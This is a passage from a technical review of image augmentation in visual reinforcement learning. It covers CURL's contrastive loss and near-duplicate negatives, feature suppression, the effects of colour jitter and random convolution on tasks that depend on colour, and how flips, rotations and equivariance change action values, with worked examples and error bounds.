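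To test whether the images were the reason for CURL's weaker results on the harder tasks, Srinivas and colleagues trained a network to predict the robot's joint data from three frames. Its error was low on tasks where CURL kept up with the agent that had joint data, higher on Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, and highest on tasks such as Humanoid and Swimmer, where no image-based method had made progress. They suggest that the images may lack some of this information.

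That may well hold for Humanoid, but it explains Cheetah Run poorly, because RAD got most of the way to the joint-data score from images of the same simulator. The network in their test also worked from pixels, so the test could not show what CURL's encoder had discarded. The Cheetah results are consistent with the contrastive loss making the encoder drop something the task needs, perhaps fine details of the legs, but nobody measured this in these experiments.

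On the 26 Atari games, CURL reached a median of 17.5% of human performance, against 16.1% for the same agent without it. Kostrikov and colleagues had listed CURL at 24.8%, but the final version of Srinivas and colleagues' paper uses different code and 20 runs per game instead of 3. CURL improved performance on 18 of the games according to the paper's table, or 19 according to its text. Srinivas and colleagues cut the weight of the contrastive loss to a twentieth for Pong, Freeway, Boxing and Private Eye, so the full weight probably hurt performance in some of those games.

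These runs also bear on the two games in which DrQ got worse. In Assault, CURL's crops raised the score from 431 to 601, which makes it less likely that losing frame position hurt DrQ there. In Private Eye, 15 of CURL's 20 runs scored exactly 100, three scored 0, and two scored 1,357 and 1,510. Four runs at 100 and one at 1,357 average 351, almost exactly what DrQ's agent scored over five runs without augmentation, so one lucky run among those five would explain the whole drop.

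### When a negative looks like the anchor

The negatives stop the encoder from collapsing to a constant output, which would give every key the same score. But CURL treats every other observation in the batch as a negative, even though two observations can look almost the same. *Masked Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xia et al., 2020) points out that successive frames are highly correlated, while CURL treats them as independent.

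Suppose two observations show a block on a plain background, at pixel 40 in one and pixel 44 in the other. CURL's crops put the first block anywhere from 25 to 40 and the second anywhere from 29 to 44. If a query shows the block between 29 and 40, which happens for 12 of the 16 possible crops, it could have come from either observation. The encoder can identify the matching key only if the block falls outside that range in the query and in at least one of the two keys. This happens with probability 0.25 × (1 − 0.75²), or 11%, and otherwise the encoder can only guess.

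With just these two observations in the batch, the lowest achievable average loss is 0.89 × log 2, or 0.62. An encoder that gives both the same representation has a loss of log 2, or 0.69, so learning to tell 40 from 44 lowers the loss only slightly. But if the blocks are 16 or more pixels apart, their crops never coincide, and the encoder can bring the loss close to zero by recording roughly where the block is.

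CURL's loss favours partial rather than full invariance to position. A penalty that only pulled crops together would merge each block position with its neighbours, and so merge all positions across the frame. The negatives keep distant positions apart, so the encoder blurs only nearby ones. In a task like the earlier one, where a gripper must drop a block past an unmarked line, this blur is large enough to matter, and only the critic's loss would work against it.

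Near-duplicates also distort what else the encoder learns. In the earlier example, the query had scores of 2, 0 and 1. If the second negative is instead a near-copy of the anchor that also scores 2, the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.76. Training then pulls the positive key closer with a strength of 0.53 and pushes the near-copy away with a strength of 0.47, although the two pictures are practically the same. The encoder can do both only by finding some detail that tells them apart, such as a mark on the floor.

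How often this happens depends on the agent's experience. If the buffer holds 1,000 observations, a batch of 512 contains the frame right after a given one about 40% of the time. With 100,000 observations, that falls to 0.5%. But a running robot repeats its stride, so similar frames from different moments keep turning up however large the buffer grows. Zhang and colleagues count overlap between images as a benefit because two similar crops usually belong to the same category in classification, but an agent has no guarantee that similar frames are equivalent in this way.

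Methods built on CURL treat these cases in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues interpret the InfoNCE probability as the agent's belief that two crops match. They define curiosity as one minus this belief, and use it to replay surprising observations more often and to give the agent an extra reward for finding them. In the example, the near-copy in the batch lowers the belief from 0.67 to 0.47, so a scene the agent has seen many times would count as more novel. They describe matching the query with a wrong key as a source of curiosity, but treat it as a sign that the encoder still has something to learn.

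M-CURL, a method by Zhu and colleagues, deliberately uses similar negatives. It hides some of the encodings from a run of consecutive observations and trains a second network to fill them in from the rest. Each filled-in vector must match the true encoding of its own moment better than those of neighbouring moments, which forces the encoder to encode small changes over time. M-CURL beat CURL on 14 of 16 control tasks and 21 of 26 Atari games, but it also adds the second network, so the gain may not come from the negatives.

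### What should survive the crops, in theory

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what an ideal encoder of this kind retains. They model an image as x = f(c, s), where c and s are lists of numbers that together describe the scene. Content, c, is whatever the augmentation always leaves alone. Style, s, is whatever it can change. For CURL's crops, frame position is style, and the positions of objects relative to each other are content, apart from what the border cuts off.

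Their main theorem concerns an encoder g with as many outputs as there are content variables, which minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

where x̃ is the altered copy of x and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely and evenly the encodings spread. The theorem concludes that g(x) is an invertible function of c, so it contains all of the content and none of the style. The first term removes style, because an output that depended on style would differ between x and x̃. The second term keeps content, because content costs nothing under the first term and helps the encodings to spread. InfoNCE approaches this objective as the number of negatives grows.

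The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The image determines the scene completely, and f is smooth in both directions.
- Every combination of content and style can occur, with a smooth probability density.
- The augmentation leaves content exactly as it was, and every style variable has some chance of changing.
- There is unlimited data, and training finds the best possible encoder.

In simulations that met the assumptions, von Kügelgen and colleagues could always recover content from the encoding almost perfectly (a score of 0.98 or more out of 1). They could hardly recover style when all the variables were independent (0.07), but the score rose to 0.80 when style depended on content. So an encoder can discard style as the theorem requires, and a later network can still infer much of it from the content. They also found that an encoder with spare outputs uses them to store some style,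 since that increases the spread of the encodings. CURL's encoding has 50 numbers, probably more than a simple robot task needs, which is another reason to expect that some information about frame position survives.

The results with images matched the theorem only partly. The researchers rendered objects of seven kinds, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon, and trained an encoder with InfoNCE on altered copies of the images. With small crops alone, they could recover only the background colour from the encoding, which they did perfectly. Object position scored 0.00, as the theorem predicts. But object class scored 0.14, the level of random guessing among seven classes, even though cropping doesn't change an object's class. When they added colour distortion, class rose to 1.00. Object position also rose, to 0.69, although the crops varied it just as before.

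Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the choice of augmentation implicitly defines what counts as content and style. That is true in their model, but this experiment shows that an encoder can also drop content that the augmentation did not change.

### Features that crowd each other out

Each picture had its own background colour, which the crops preserved, so the encoder could find the right key without learning the object's shape. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) call this feature suppression and build data sets to measure it.

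In one experiment, an encoder was trained with a contrastive loss on random crops of a 112×112 canvas containing two handwritten digits. One digit was always 20 pixels wide. When the other was the same size, a simple classifier using the encoding recognised the 20-pixel digit 98.7% of the time. Accuracy on that digit fell to 87.5% when the other was 50 pixels wide, and to 24.9% at 60 pixels, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network. Accuracy on the large digit stayed at about 99%. Training with labels kept accuracy above 99% for both digits. Crowding alone did not cause the drop, since accuracy did not suffer with eight small digits of equal size.

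This result is worrying for robotics, where a large arm and a small block pose a similar problem. The arm's pose may be enough to tell almost any two observations apart, and the contrastive loss would then do little to make the encoder represent the block. In the control tasks on which Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL, the large moving object in the image is usually what the agent has to control, so the same tendency would do no harm.

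In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues attached a random number to each image as extra colour channels that the augmentation left unchanged. A few bits of this number were enough to stop the encoder from learning anything useful about the picture. Larger batches, other contrastive losses and a momentum encoder like CURL's did not fix this. They attributed the failure to the loss being close to its minimum once a feature singles out the right key, so that reducing it further does little to teach the encoder other features. A random 14-bit feature can take 16,384 values, so in a batch of 512 the chance that at least one negative shares the query's value is only 3%.

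Better optimisation would not necessarily help. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves, in an idealised setting, that for any feature, some encoder that suppresses it and some encoder that distinguishes it both reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss. This is probably consistent with the theorem on content and style, because an encoding can often spread out evenly using only part of the content, unless it has exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables.

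*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) describes an optimal encoder for crops that wrap around the edges of the image, combined with changes in brightness, contrast and sharpness. For images with the same statistics everywhere in the frame, one optimal encoder breaks the image into waves and records the strength of each wave, but not where its peaks lie. A shift moves only the peaks, so the encoding ignores position.

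This encoding would be useless for many robot tasks, because rotating a picture by 180 degrees also leaves the strength of every wave unchanged. If a square block and a round target lie on a plain table, the encoding is the same whether the block is to the left or right of the target, so an agent could not tell which way to push. Torralba and Weiss see no reason to expect such encodings to be useful for recognition, and they get better ones from harder augmentations. Their theorem also doesn't describe CURL directly, because a camera view with the floor at the bottom and a robot in the middle does not have the same statistics everywhere. CURL's encoder can also use the location of each feature in the image.

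Recent work treats suppression as an established problem and looks for remedies. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which applies contrastive learning to leukaemia diagnosis, defines an encoding as suppressing features if it misses at least one on a list of target features. A designer therefore has to name the features that matter before anyone can tell whether the encoder has dropped one. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a paper on audio, describes one remedy, drawing a query's negatives from its own cluster of similar examples. If they all share the easy feature, the encoder has to use another.

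For an agent, this remedy has a problem with near-duplicate frames. If the arm is in the same pose in two frames but the block has moved, the pair is valuable because the block's position is the only difference between them. A pair that differs only by a shift is harmful, because the crops are meant to make the encoder ignore shifts. You can't distinguish the two kinds of pair by how similar the frames are, because what matters is whether the remaining difference is relevant to the task.

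### When the agent produces its own data

The theorem on content and style allows scene variables to depend on each other, but it requires every combination of their values to have nonzero probability. An agent's replay buffer seldom meets this condition. If the gripper has held the block in every stored observation, the gripper's position determines the block's, and training does not push the encoder to represent the two separately. The theorem then does not cover an observation in which the block slips out.

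Other assumptions also fail. Successive observations are not independent draws, their distribution changes as the policy improves, and an arm can hide the block so that the image no longer determines the scene. Whether the block is gripped is a discrete variable, while the proof assumes continuous ones.

The agent's policy may make the problem worse. CURL first fills its buffer with the behaviour of a random agent. If that agent never touches the block, the block sits in the same place in every observation and doesn't help distinguish one from another. The contrastive loss then doesn't train the encoder to represent the block, and a policy that relies on this encoder may be slow to discover that the block can move. The work described here doesn't test whether this happens often, and in CURL the critic could correct it once the block starts to affect the reward.

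Srinivas and colleagues recommend CURL over RAD and DrQ for cases without a rich reward, such as pre-training an encoder for several later tasks. In those cases, no critic would restore a feature that the contrastive loss had suppressed.

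## Colour changes when colour carries information

Colour augmentations change the colours in an image but not where things appear, unlike shifts and crops. Ma and colleagues explain that they are meant to imitate changes in lighting and weather, so that the policy doesn't come to depend on colours that happened to accompany reward during training. A designer who uses one assumes that colour is irrelevant to the task, which is false if the agent has to fetch the red block.

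### What each alteration merges

A colour image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Suppose a grey table holds a single block, which may be red (200, 50, 50), blue (50, 50, 200), yellow (200, 200, 50) or dark red (100, 25, 25).

Grayscale keeps only brightness, which *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) computes by averaging the three colour values. The red and blue blocks both average 100, so they turn the same grey. The yellow block averages 150 and the dark red one 50, so an agent can still tell those two from the others.

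RAD's colour jitter converts each pixel to hue (its position on the colour wheel, in degrees), saturation (how vivid it is) and value (how bright it is), then adds random noise to all three. Enough noise in the hue turns the red block blue or yellow. Differences in brightness remain if the noise in the value is small.

*Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) introduced random convolution, which replaces each of a pixel's three colour values with a weighted sum of the 27 values in the 3×3 patch around it, using new random weights at every training iteration. This scrambles colour, brightness and fine texture, but objects keep their positions and mostly keep their outlines. Lee and colleagues leave 10% of the inputs unaltered, because training on only scrambled images can make learning harder.

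Channel shuffling puts the three numbers in a random order. It can turn red into green or blue, but never yellow, because yellow has two high numbers and red has one.

The table gives the pairs of blocks that an exactly invariant encoder could still tell apart.

| Alteration | Red and blue | Red and yellow | Red and dark red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Merged | Apart | Apart |
| Hue jitter over the whole wheel | Merged | Merged | Apart |
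| Channel shuffling | Merged | Apart | Apart |
| Random convolution | Merged | Merged | Merged |

More colour information survives when the picture contains two blocks. Hue jitter, shuffling and random convolution change the whole picture in the same way, so two red blocks still match each other afterwards, and a red and a blue one still differ. Only grayscale can make the red and blue blocks identical. As Lee and colleagues argue, an agent should therefore still be able to match objects by colour after random convolution. It may no longer be able to tell which of them was red.

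### RAD on unseen levels

Laskin and colleagues tested colour augmentations on ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. They trained agents on 100 or 200 levels of a game and scored them on new levels. They used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which trains on the agent's latest experience instead of a replay buffer. Each agent trained for 20 million steps, and each score is an average over three runs. Of the augmentations, the table includes only crops and those that concern colour.

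| Game and training levels | Plain PPO | Grayscale | Colour jitter | Random convolution | Crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish, 100 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| BigFish, 200 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| StarPilot, 100 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 15.0 | 7.4 | 20.3 |
| StarPilot, 200 | 20.3 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 11.0 | 24.3 |
| Jumper, 100 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Jumper, 200 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

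In BigFish, where a fish grows by eating smaller fish, colour jitter cut the score with 200 levels by about two thirds and random convolution cut it by slightly more, while crops raised it by 56%. The standard deviations between runs were 0.1 to 0.8, far smaller than the drops. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, random convolution roughly halved the score with both 100 and 200 levels, and colour jitter lowered it only with 100.

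In Jumper, the player searches a map for a carrot. Colour jitter scored highest of the augmentations with 100 training levels, but its lead over plain PPO was only 0.9, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, and it disappeared with 200 levels. Laskin and colleagues attribute the small effects in this game to its changing map layouts, which altering the image does not reproduce.

They then used a modified CoinRun, a simpler relative of Jumper in which the agent runs to a coin at the right-hand end of the level. They trained agents on 500 levels drawn from half of the game's visual themes (styles of background, floor, player and moving obstacle) and tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Here random convolution, colour jitter and a version of cutout that covers a patch with a random colour all beat random crops.

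The test changes how everything looks but not the task, so treating colour as irrelevant is correct by construction here. Lee and colleagues had run a purer version, training on a single CoinRun level and then changing only the style of the background. Plain PPO succeeded on 34.6% of the new versions, grayscale on 26.9%, colour jitter on 43.1% and random convolution on 76.7%, although every agent achieved at least 93% on its training level. Grayscale probably did so little because it gives the agent one alternative look, whereas random convolution generates a new one at each iteration.

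Other papers report similar gains when colours differ between training and use. In *Efficient Scheduling of Data Augmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), colour jitter raised PPO's scores on unseen backgrounds by 14% to 21% in the ProcGen games Climber, Jumper and Ninja. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolution works better than blending in photographs when the test strongly changes the colours, and worse when the test background is a video. In *ExoGS* (2026), which trains robots on partly synthetic images, colour jitter gave the largest gain of any augmentation, because the synthetic colours never quite matched the real ones.

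The gain from training on colour changes can also be small. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) randomly recoloured every object in the standard simulated robot tasks. The best agents, trained with crops but no recolouring, lost half their score only when each colour channel could shift by up to 60% of its range. Training on the recoloured scenes raised scores only slightly. These tasks show one robot against a plain background, and its shape and motion seem to be enough for the agent to control it.

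### Did the agents need the colours?

The ProcGen table shows that the same augmentation can help in one game and badly hurt performance in another. It does not show that BigFish and StarPilot depend on colour.

This explanation fits BigFish less well, because whether a fish is food or a threat depends on its size, which recolouring doesn't change. Colour might still help the agent find its own fish among the others or separate fish from the background, but Laskin and colleagues did not test this.

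The grayscale scores in StarPilot also count against it. With 100 levels, grayscale cut the score from 18.0 to 10.6, but with 200 it matched plain PPO. If the game had needed something that grayscale removes, more levels should not have closed the gap. (RAD converts only some of the images to grey, so the agent could also have gone on using colour in the rest.)

A simpler explanation is that scrambled images are harder to learn from. Lee and colleagues mention that random inputs can lower performance in training, and Ma and colleagues' measurements of "hardness", described earlier, are consistent with this. An agent that hasn't learned the game well has little to carry over to new levels. We can't tell this explanation apart from lost information using the scores on unseen levels.

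One also can't safely predict an alteration's effect from what it preserves. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. Without augmentation, it got 40.3% right, which is worse than guessing. Grayscale raised accuracy to 70.9%, although it preserves brightness and so shouldn't have helped much. Accuracy was 43.5% with colour jitter and 84.4% with random convolution.

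### Tasks that turn on colour

Testing whether the loss of colour is what hurts performance requires a task in which colour determines the right action. Agarwal, Machado and colleagues (2021) used a suitable game in *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In it, a white block slides towards an obstacle and must jump at exactly the right distance. They trained on 18 combinations of obstacle position and floor height and tested on the remaining 268.

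In the original game, where colour means nothing, agents trained with random convolution solved 34% to 71% of the test tasks, depending on which 18 combinations they trained on, against 9% to 18% for agents with ordinary regularisation. In a second version, the agent had to jump over red obstacles but strike green ones. The agent with random convolution solved 6.2% of the red tasks, and the agent without it solved 19.5%. Both scores are low, so the colour rule was hard to learn even without the augmentation. But the game was otherwise the same, and the effect of the augmentation reversed once colour mattered.

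Lee and colleagues tried something similar with gold and silver coins in CoinRun. An agent could solve that task from the coins' locations alone, so the task doesn't test whether the agent could still tell gold from silver.

The clearest evidence comes from robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations, without any reward. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, to follow written instructions to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. They trained it once without augmentation, once with wide changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, and once with all of these except hue. Each version made 80 attempts on a real arm under normal light. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

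| Training | Success | Wrong ball | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Hue and the rest | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| The rest, hue fixed | 76 | 0 | 4 |

With hue jitter, the robot handled the ball well but chose between red and blue roughly at random. Five other versions kept the hue fixed and varied the other image changes. Each had 40 attempts, and none failed in normal light by taking the wrong ball.

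A standard benchmark would not have revealed this. On three suites of simulated tasks, the version with hue jitter did about as well as the one without, and turning the images grey barely affected it. On one suite it scored 89.8% in colour and 90.5% in grey, while the unaugmented version fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. Watanabe and colleagues explain that such benchmarks rarely require a robot to choose between objects of the same shape by colour. Hue jitter also did no harm in a task with a single red ball, and it kept the robot working under a coloured spotlight that reduced the unaugmented version's score to zero.

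The hue difference between the red and blue balls survived the jitter. The hue change could be any rotation of the colour wheel, so a red ball could take on any colour, but both balls rotated together. Red sits 120 degrees past blue before and after any rotation, so a model could have worked out which ball had been red by comparing the two. Similarly, shifting an image moves the painted line along with the block and preserves their relative position. SmolVLA didn't learn the colour comparison, perhaps because 240 demonstrations were too few or because a model is unlikely to find such an odd rule. A model can therefore stop using a distinction that augmentation has only made harder to detect.

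Another test used red and pink balls, which share a hue and differ mainly in saturation and brightness. The version with the hue fixed had trained on large changes to both. A model exactly invariant to those changes would have confused the balls, but this version took the wrong one in only 3 of 40 attempts, against 13 for the unaugmented version and 15 for the one with hue jitter. A likely reason is that the change scaled both balls by the same factor, so the red one generally remained more vivid. Picking the more vivid ball is an easier rule to learn than picking the one whose hue is 120 degrees further round the colour wheel.

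Hue jitter lowered the success rate of a larger model, π0.5, only from 47.5% to 40.0%, well within the uncertainty, because that model already chose the wrong ball in nearly half of its attempts. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining is the reason. They also describe the damage to SmolVLA as a loss in its visual encoder, but they had frozen that encoder during training, so the encodings must have been the same in all three versions. The later layers, which turn encodings into movements, had learned to disregard colour, so the policy became invariant to colour although the encoder did not.

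Designers who want an encoder to tolerate changes in lighting without losing colour information can leave the hue unchanged. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), a paper on image recognition, instead proposes allowing only the colour changes that real light sources produce. The paper argues that the value of colour invariance depends on the later task. It helps in recognising vehicles, which come in any colour, but hurts in recognising birds and vegetables.

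### A puzzle where recolouring beat cropping

The Sliding Puzzles Gym uses the puzzle in which a player slides eight tiles around a 3×3 grid until they form a picture. Each training run draws a pool of photographs, and each episode cuts one of them into tiles. The reward depends on how far the tiles are from their correct places, with a penalty for impossible moves and a bonus for finishing. A larger pool makes the images more varied without changing the rules.

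De Oliveira and colleagues first chose an augmentation for three methods that need one: RAD, CURL and SPR (which trains an agent to predict its own future encodings). On pools of five photographs, they compared crops, shifts, grayscale, channel shuffling, inverted colours and colour jitter to find what let the agent learn in the fewest steps. For all three methods, the best choice was to turn the image grey with a probability of 20% and then shuffle the channels.

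Shuffling the channels doesn't change a grey image, because each pixel's three channel values are equal. One image in five therefore stays grey. Each of the others gets one of six channel orders, including the original, so about 13% of all images are unchanged and 67% come out in false colours.

The table shows how many million steps each agent needed to solve 80% of its puzzles, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. All the agents build on SAC.

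| Agent | 1 photograph | 5 photographs | 10 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no augmentation | 0.33 | 0.91 | 2.03 |
| SAC with RAD | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| SAC with CURL | 0.46 | 1.56 | 5.24 |

RAD saved 27% of the steps with one photograph and 60% with ten. CURL was slower than no augmentation, and de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that matching altered copies teaches little when the photographs have no structure in common. However, it is not entirely clear which augmentations each method used. According to the text, every method used grayscale and shuffling, but the appendix lists crops for CURL and SPR, and crops, shuffling and colour jitter for RAD. If the appendix is right, the table doesn't measure the effect of recolouring alone.

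They attribute the winning pair's success to simplifying the image and stopping the agent from memorising particular colours, while preserving the structure of the picture. In the ball task, however, recolouring can turn an image of one state into an image of another. A scene with the red ball on the left can come to look like one with the blue ball there, which calls for a different movement. Recolouring a scrambled photograph leaves its tiles in the same places, so the best move is the same and DrQ's condition on the value of every action holds, as long as the tiles remain recognisable. The exceptions would be tiles with no detail, such as plain sky and plain lawn, which differ in little but colour.

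Crops are a worse fit because they can remove part of what identifies a tile, though they preserve the tiles' order. When the agent uses crops, the environment draws the puzzle at 100×100 pixels, so each tile is about 33 pixels wide and an 84×84 window can cut off nearly half of a tile at the edge.

The selection test measured only how fast agents learned their training pictures. De Oliveira and colleagues also tested the trained agents on altered versions of those pictures, including crops, shifts and inverted colours. When trained on one photograph, RAD solved 62% of the altered puzzles and plain SAC solved 45%. When trained on ten, RAD solved 30% and SAC 46%. The margins of error are about 11 to 15 points. On photographs the agents had never seen, every method scored close to zero.

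## Flips and rotations, which change what actions mean

A flip mirrors an image and a rotation turns it about its centre. An agent's stored images come with actions, and if the correct action in the original is "push left", the correct action in its mirror image is "push right". Colour changes did harm in the ball task by obscuring which ball was which, but flips and rotations can do harm even when every object stays recognisable, because they can change which action is correct.

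### The mirrored cart-pole

In the cart-pole task, a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged on top, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. If the pole leans right, the agent has to push right to bring the cart back under it.

Let M stand for mirroring. Ms is the state s with every position, lean and speed reversed, and Ma is the push opposite to a. V(s) is the value of a state, meaning the Q-value of the best action there. A designer who flips images could have any of three claims in mind:

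- V(s) = V(Ms). The mirrored state is worth as much as the original.
- Q(s, a) = Q(Ms, a). The same push is worth as much in both states.
- Q(s, a) = Q(Ms, Ma). A push is worth as much as the opposite push in the mirrored state.

If the track and the reward favour neither side, the claims about V and about the opposite push hold for the best possible play. The proof goes by the number of steps left. With none left, every state is worth 0. Suppose V(s) = V(Ms) for every state with k steps left. If push a takes the cart-pole from s to s′ and earns r, the opposite push takes it from Ms to Ms′ and also earns r. With k + 1 steps left,

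Q(Ms, Ma) = r + γV(Ms′) = r + γV(s′) = Q(s, a)

The best push in Ms is therefore the mirror of the best push in s, and the two states are again worth the same.

A designer who flips the image but keeps the stored action assumes that the same push is equally good in both images. This is DrQ's condition applied to flips. The assumption is false when balancing a pole, because pushing right saves a pole that leans right and topples one that leans left.

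Suppose that when the pole leans right, pushing right is worth 10 and pushing left is worth 2, and that these values swap when it leans left. The buffer contains each combination of lean and push equally often, and training flips each image with probability p but keeps the action. Of the training images that show a right lean, a share 1 − p are originals, for which pushing right is worth 10. The rest are flipped images of a left lean, for which pushing right is worth 2. A critic that minimises squared error therefore values pushing right, when the pole leans right, at the average, 10(1 − p) + 2p.

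| Lean | Push | True value | Learned, p = 0.1 | Learned, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 10 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Right | Left | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |
| Left | Left | 10 | 9.2 | 6 |

If training flips half the images, the critic values both pushes equally, and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. If it flips a tenth of them, the gap between good and bad pushes shrinks from 8 to 6.4, and the agent still chooses correctly. In general, flipping a fraction p of the images multiplies the gap by 1 − 2p. Real training would probably do somewhat worse, because the critic's targets contain its own values for the next state, which shrink too.

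A network that predicted only V would learn the correct value, 10, at any p.

### How DrQ and RAD tested them

Kostrikov and colleagues flipped images with a probability of only 0.1 and rotated them by at most 5 degrees. Tests with settings this mild show little about how much damage a flip can do. A small rotation tilts the track along with the pole, so the angle between them doesn't change, just as a shift doesn't change the distance between a block and a painted line. An encoder that ignored the track would have more trouble, because a 5-degree rotation could make a pole leaning 3 degrees to the right look like one leaning 2 degrees to the left.

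RAD used much larger rotations, turning each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random, and its flip mirrored the image left to right. Laskin and colleagues tested both on the control tasks and ProcGen. Crops did better than either on Walker Walk and on the ProcGen games BigFish and StarPilot. As with the colour augmentations, some of the difference may come from the images being harder to learn from, not from wrong action labels.

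Rotating an image by a quarter turn causes a different problem from flipping it. In a rotated picture of the cart-pole, gravity seems to pull sideways, and no push the agent can make corresponds to what the picture shows. The critic therefore learns values for situations that never occur in the task.

Sometimes changing the action along with the image doesn't help either. *rQdia* gives the example of an agent rewarded for moving right. If a designer rotates the image by 180 degrees and reverses the action, the altered example shows the agent being rewarded for moving left. Because the reward depends on direction, it is wrong to assume that either the original push or the opposite push has the same value in the rotated image.

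### Equivariance

In cart-pole, the repair is to flip the action whenever the image is flipped. A stored step (s, a, r, s′) then gives a second valid step, (Ms, Ma, r, Ms′). A designer can also build the relation into the network. A function f is equivariant to a set of transformations if, for every transformation g in the set and every input x,

f(gx) = g f(x)

On the left, g acts on the input, for example by mirroring an image. On the right, it acts on the output, for example by reversing a push. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves the output unchanged.

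In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) require the policy to satisfy π(gs) = gπ(s) and the critic to satisfy Q(gs, ga) = Q(s, a). They tie the network's weights together so that both equations hold regardless of what the network learns.

Suppose an encoder has two outputs, one for how far a pole leans right and one for how far it leans left. A pole leaning 10 degrees to the right gives (10, 0), and its mirror image gives (0, 10). Flipping the image swaps the two numbers, so the encoder is equivariant. The policy can subtract the second number from the first, getting +10 or −10, and use the sign to choose which way to push. An invariant encoder has to give both images the same output, such as the sum, 10, which gives the size of the lean but not its direction.

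The critic still merges inputs, but now it merges the state-action pair (s, a) with its mirror image (Ms, Ma). The two pairs have the same value, so the agent learns about both from experience with either. A flip alone doesn't create the chains that made shifts risky, because flipping twice restores the original.

Wang and colleagues made a mirror-equivariant version of DrQ-v2 and ran it on seven control tasks, including cart-pole. It learned faster than the ordinary version on all seven, with the biggest gains on the harder tasks, though one run of each version failed on the pendulum swing-up task. It learned faster even though the images were not quite symmetric. The scenes have a checkered floor and random stars in the background, so a mirrored image usually shows a scene that the agent never meets.

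They also varied the camera angle in simulated robot tasks such as picking up a block. Rotating the image is the same as rotating the objects only when the camera is directly overhead, because the table appears foreshortened from the side. The equivariant agent got worse as they lowered the camera, especially between 30 and 15 degrees above the horizontal, while an ordinary network did about the same or better.

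### What the wrong symmetry costs

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, sort the possibilities by comparing the symmetry built into a network with the true function f. For an input x that can occur and a transformation g, the symmetry is

- correct if gx can also occur and f(gx) = g f(x),
- incorrect if gx can occur but f(gx) ≠ g f(x),
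- extrinsic if gx never occurs.

The same transformation can be correct, incorrect and extrinsic within one task. In digit recognition, a half turn is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which becomes a 9, and extrinsic for 4, which becomes a shape readers wouldn't see.

They prove that an incorrect symmetry sets a floor under a network's error, however large the network and however much data it has. The simplest case is an invariant network h that predicts a number. Take an orbit, which is the set of inputs that the transformations turn into one another. Let fᵢ be the true answers for these inputs and wᵢ their relative frequencies, which add up to 1. The network must give the same answer c to all of them. With m for the average Σ wᵢfᵢ, its expected squared error on the orbit is

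Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − c)² = Σ wᵢ(fᵢ − m)² + (m − c)²

The cross term drops out because deviations from an average cancel. The first term on the right is the variance of the true answers, which doesn't depend on c. The network can do no better than c = m, which leaves the variance. Summing over orbits, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

error(h) ≥ Σ P(orbit) × variance of f on the orbit

In the cart-pole example, pushing right is worth 10 in one state and 2 in its mirror image. If both states are equally common, the average is 6 and the variance is 16. The typical error is 4, half the difference between the values, as it was for two merged states in the section on shifts. If the pole leans right 80% of the time, the average is 8.4 and the variance falls to 10.24. If the action flips along with the image, both values are 10 and the variance is zero.

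For an equivariant network, the bound is similar, but each answer is transformed back before averaging. Suppose the best push is +1 when the pole leans right and −1 when it leans left. An invariant policy trained to imitate these pushes would do best by outputting their average, 0, and would never move the cart. For an equivariant policy, reversing the second push gives +1 twice, so the variance is zero. If the track sloped a little and the best pushes were +1 and −0.6, reversing the second would give +1 and +0.6. The variance would then be 0.04, so a slightly wrong symmetry can add very little error.

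When an invariant network instead picks from a list of labels, it does best by giving every input in an orbit that orbit's most common label. Its error rate is at least the total probability of the inputs whose correct label is a different one.

Computing these bounds requires the true answers and their frequencies, which a designer rarely has. The bounds also apply to networks with the symmetry built in, whereas augmentation only pushes a network towards it. The size of an error doesn't determine how much it harms an agent. An average error of 4 in cart-pole destroys the policy, but the same error would be harmless if it left the ranking of the actions unchanged.

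### How closely the bounds fit

To check the bounds directly, Wang and colleagues trained networks on randomly chosen functions that lacked the networks' built-in symmetry. The measured errors were 1.002 times the bound for invariant networks and 1.001 times the bound for equivariant ones.

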